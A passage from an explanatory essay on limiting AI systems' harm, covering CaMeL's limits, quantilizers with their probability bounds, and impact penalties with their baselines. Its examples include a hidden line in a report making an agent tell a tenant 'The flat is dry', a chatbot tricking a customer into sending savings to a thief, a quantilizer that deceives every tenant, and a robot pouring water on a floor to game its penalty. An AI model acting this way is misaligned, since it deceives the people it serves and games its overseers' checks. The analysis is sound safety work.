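A chatbot that has permission to reply needs no further permission to lie or to explain how to make a poison. CaMeL's guarantee does not cover lies either. If the tenant asks for a summary of the surveyor's report, and a line hidden in the report makes the reader return "The flat is dry", the agent misinforms her even though it has followed its plan exactly.

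Speech can also give an AI access to other people's permissions, because people can be confused deputies. Suppose a chatbot without access to any bank tells a customer that criminals have got into his account and that he should move his savings to a safe one, but the account number it gives him is a thief's. He uses his own permission to make the transfer. In Miller's wider sense, the chatbot has authority over his savings for as long as he does what it recommends, just as the second program had authority over the password file. A certificate that covered this would have to include the customer among the connected objects and assume the worst about what he might do.

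### Choosing from the best of a trusted range

Removing a chatbot's permission to reply would make it useless, so some researchers have tried to limit how far an AI system can depart from behaviour that people already accept. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known method, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. If the system looks only for the most profitable strategy, it may choose one that crashes the market.

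A quantilizer does not look for the best action. It works in three steps:

1. Start from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted behaviour, such as that of a careful human trader.
2. Rank the actions by how well they are expected to achieve the goal.
3. Keep the best-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and choose among them at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

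When q is 1, the system imitates the trader. As q gets smaller, it behaves more like a system that always picks the best action it can find.

Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a. The quantilizer chooses a with probability γ(a)/q if a is among the actions it keeps, and never chooses it otherwise. Its probability is therefore at most 1/q times the original. If c(a) is the harm that a causes, and c is never negative, then

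expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

The sum is the expected harm from the trusted behaviour. The inequality holds for every kind of harm at once, as the guarantee of differential privacy does, so nobody has to define c.

Suppose the trader has a million equally likely trades to choose from, and one of them would crash the market. The base risk is one in a million. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the 10,000 most profitable trades. If the disastrous trade is one of them, the quantilizer picks it with probability one in 10,000, which is the most the bound allows. If it is also the most profitable trade, a system that always maximises profit will certainly choose it.

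This is the bound for low-bandwidth oracles with 1/q in place of 2ⁿ. A q of 0.01 corresponds to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of influence over the choice. A similar bound applies to the common practice of generating k answers from a model and keeping the best one. An answer can be chosen only if it appears among the k, so its probability of being chosen is at most k times its probability of being generated in a single try.

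### What the bound requires

A risk of one in 10,000 is small for one decision but not for a system that makes many. Over 10,000 decisions, the expected number of harms could be as high as 1, compared with 0.01 for the trader. If it is that high and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one harm is about 63%.

The calculation also needs a credible estimate of the base risk. To be 95% confident that the risk is at most one in a million, people would have to observe about three million decisions without any harm. The system must also draw from the behaviour that people observed, but in practice it would probably draw from a model trained to imitate the trader. If that model is 100 times as likely as the trader to make the disastrous trade, the bound rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻².

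Harms that depend on several decisions together are a more serious problem. Suppose a market crashes only if a system makes ten particular trades in a row, and the trader has an independent one in 100 chance of making each of them. The trader's chance of making all ten is 10⁻²⁰, so this will never happen in practice. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make each trade up to 100 times as likely, and therefore certain. If each of the ten trades is the most profitable choice at the time, the quantilizer makes all ten and the market crashes. In general, k decisions can multiply the risk of such a harm by (1/q)ᵏ.

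The quantilizer could instead make one choice among complete ten-trade plans. The bound would then be 100 × 10⁻²⁰, or 10⁻¹⁸. But selecting once from the top 1% of plans usually earns less than selecting ten times from the top 1% of trades. The step-by-step version earns more partly because it can reach combinations the trader would almost never try, and the trader's safety record is no evidence of whether those are safe.

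For deception, the bound depends on how honest the trusted people are. Suppose one in 100 of a letting agency's replies to tenants is misleading, and the misleading replies are the best at getting flats let. A quantilizer with q set to 0.01 that ranks replies by how well they get flats let keeps only the misleading ones. The bound is 0.01/0.01, or 100%, so it permits a system that deceives every tenant.

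Weapons assistance looks more promising. If the agency's staff would never explain how to make a nerve agent, the base probability is zero, and zero divided by q is still zero. The quantilizer could not give such an explanation, however useful it appeared. But a language model that imitates the staff gives nearly every possible text some small probability, so in practice the base risk would be low, not zero. A quantilizer also cannot find anything outside its base, so one that draws on the work of ordinary chemists will rarely do better than one of them would on a good day.

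### Penalties for changing too much

Impact penalties limit a system's effects on the world, where quantilizers limit its choice of actions. The system receives its usual reward minus a penalty for how far it moves the world from some baseline:

score = reward − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the world, b is the baseline, d measures the distance between them, and λ sets how much the distance matters. The designer doesn't have to list the possible harms but does have to choose a baseline, and each obvious choice causes problems.

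One baseline is the world as it was when the system started. Suppose a robot is fetching coffee in an office, and d counts the objects that have moved. If people rearrange five chairs in the meantime, the penalty is 5λ, and the robot can avoid it by putting the chairs back.

Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The robot is then not penalised for the moved chairs, because people would have moved them anyway. But suppose the robot's job is to mend a leaking pipe. Without the robot, the floor would have flooded, so a dry floor counts as a departure from the baseline. The robot can collect its reward for mending the pipe and then reduce its penalty by pouring water on the floor.

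A designer could avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The robot then has no reason to undo its own earlier actions. If it has left a tap running, doing nothing leaves it running, so turning the tap off brings no benefit and may even count as an impact.

Richens and colleagues face a similar choice when they pick a default action for measuring harm. The distance d must also measure the relevant changes. Telling the tenant "The flat is dry" does not physically change the flat, so a penalty would discourage the lie only if d included what the tenant believes and whether it is true.
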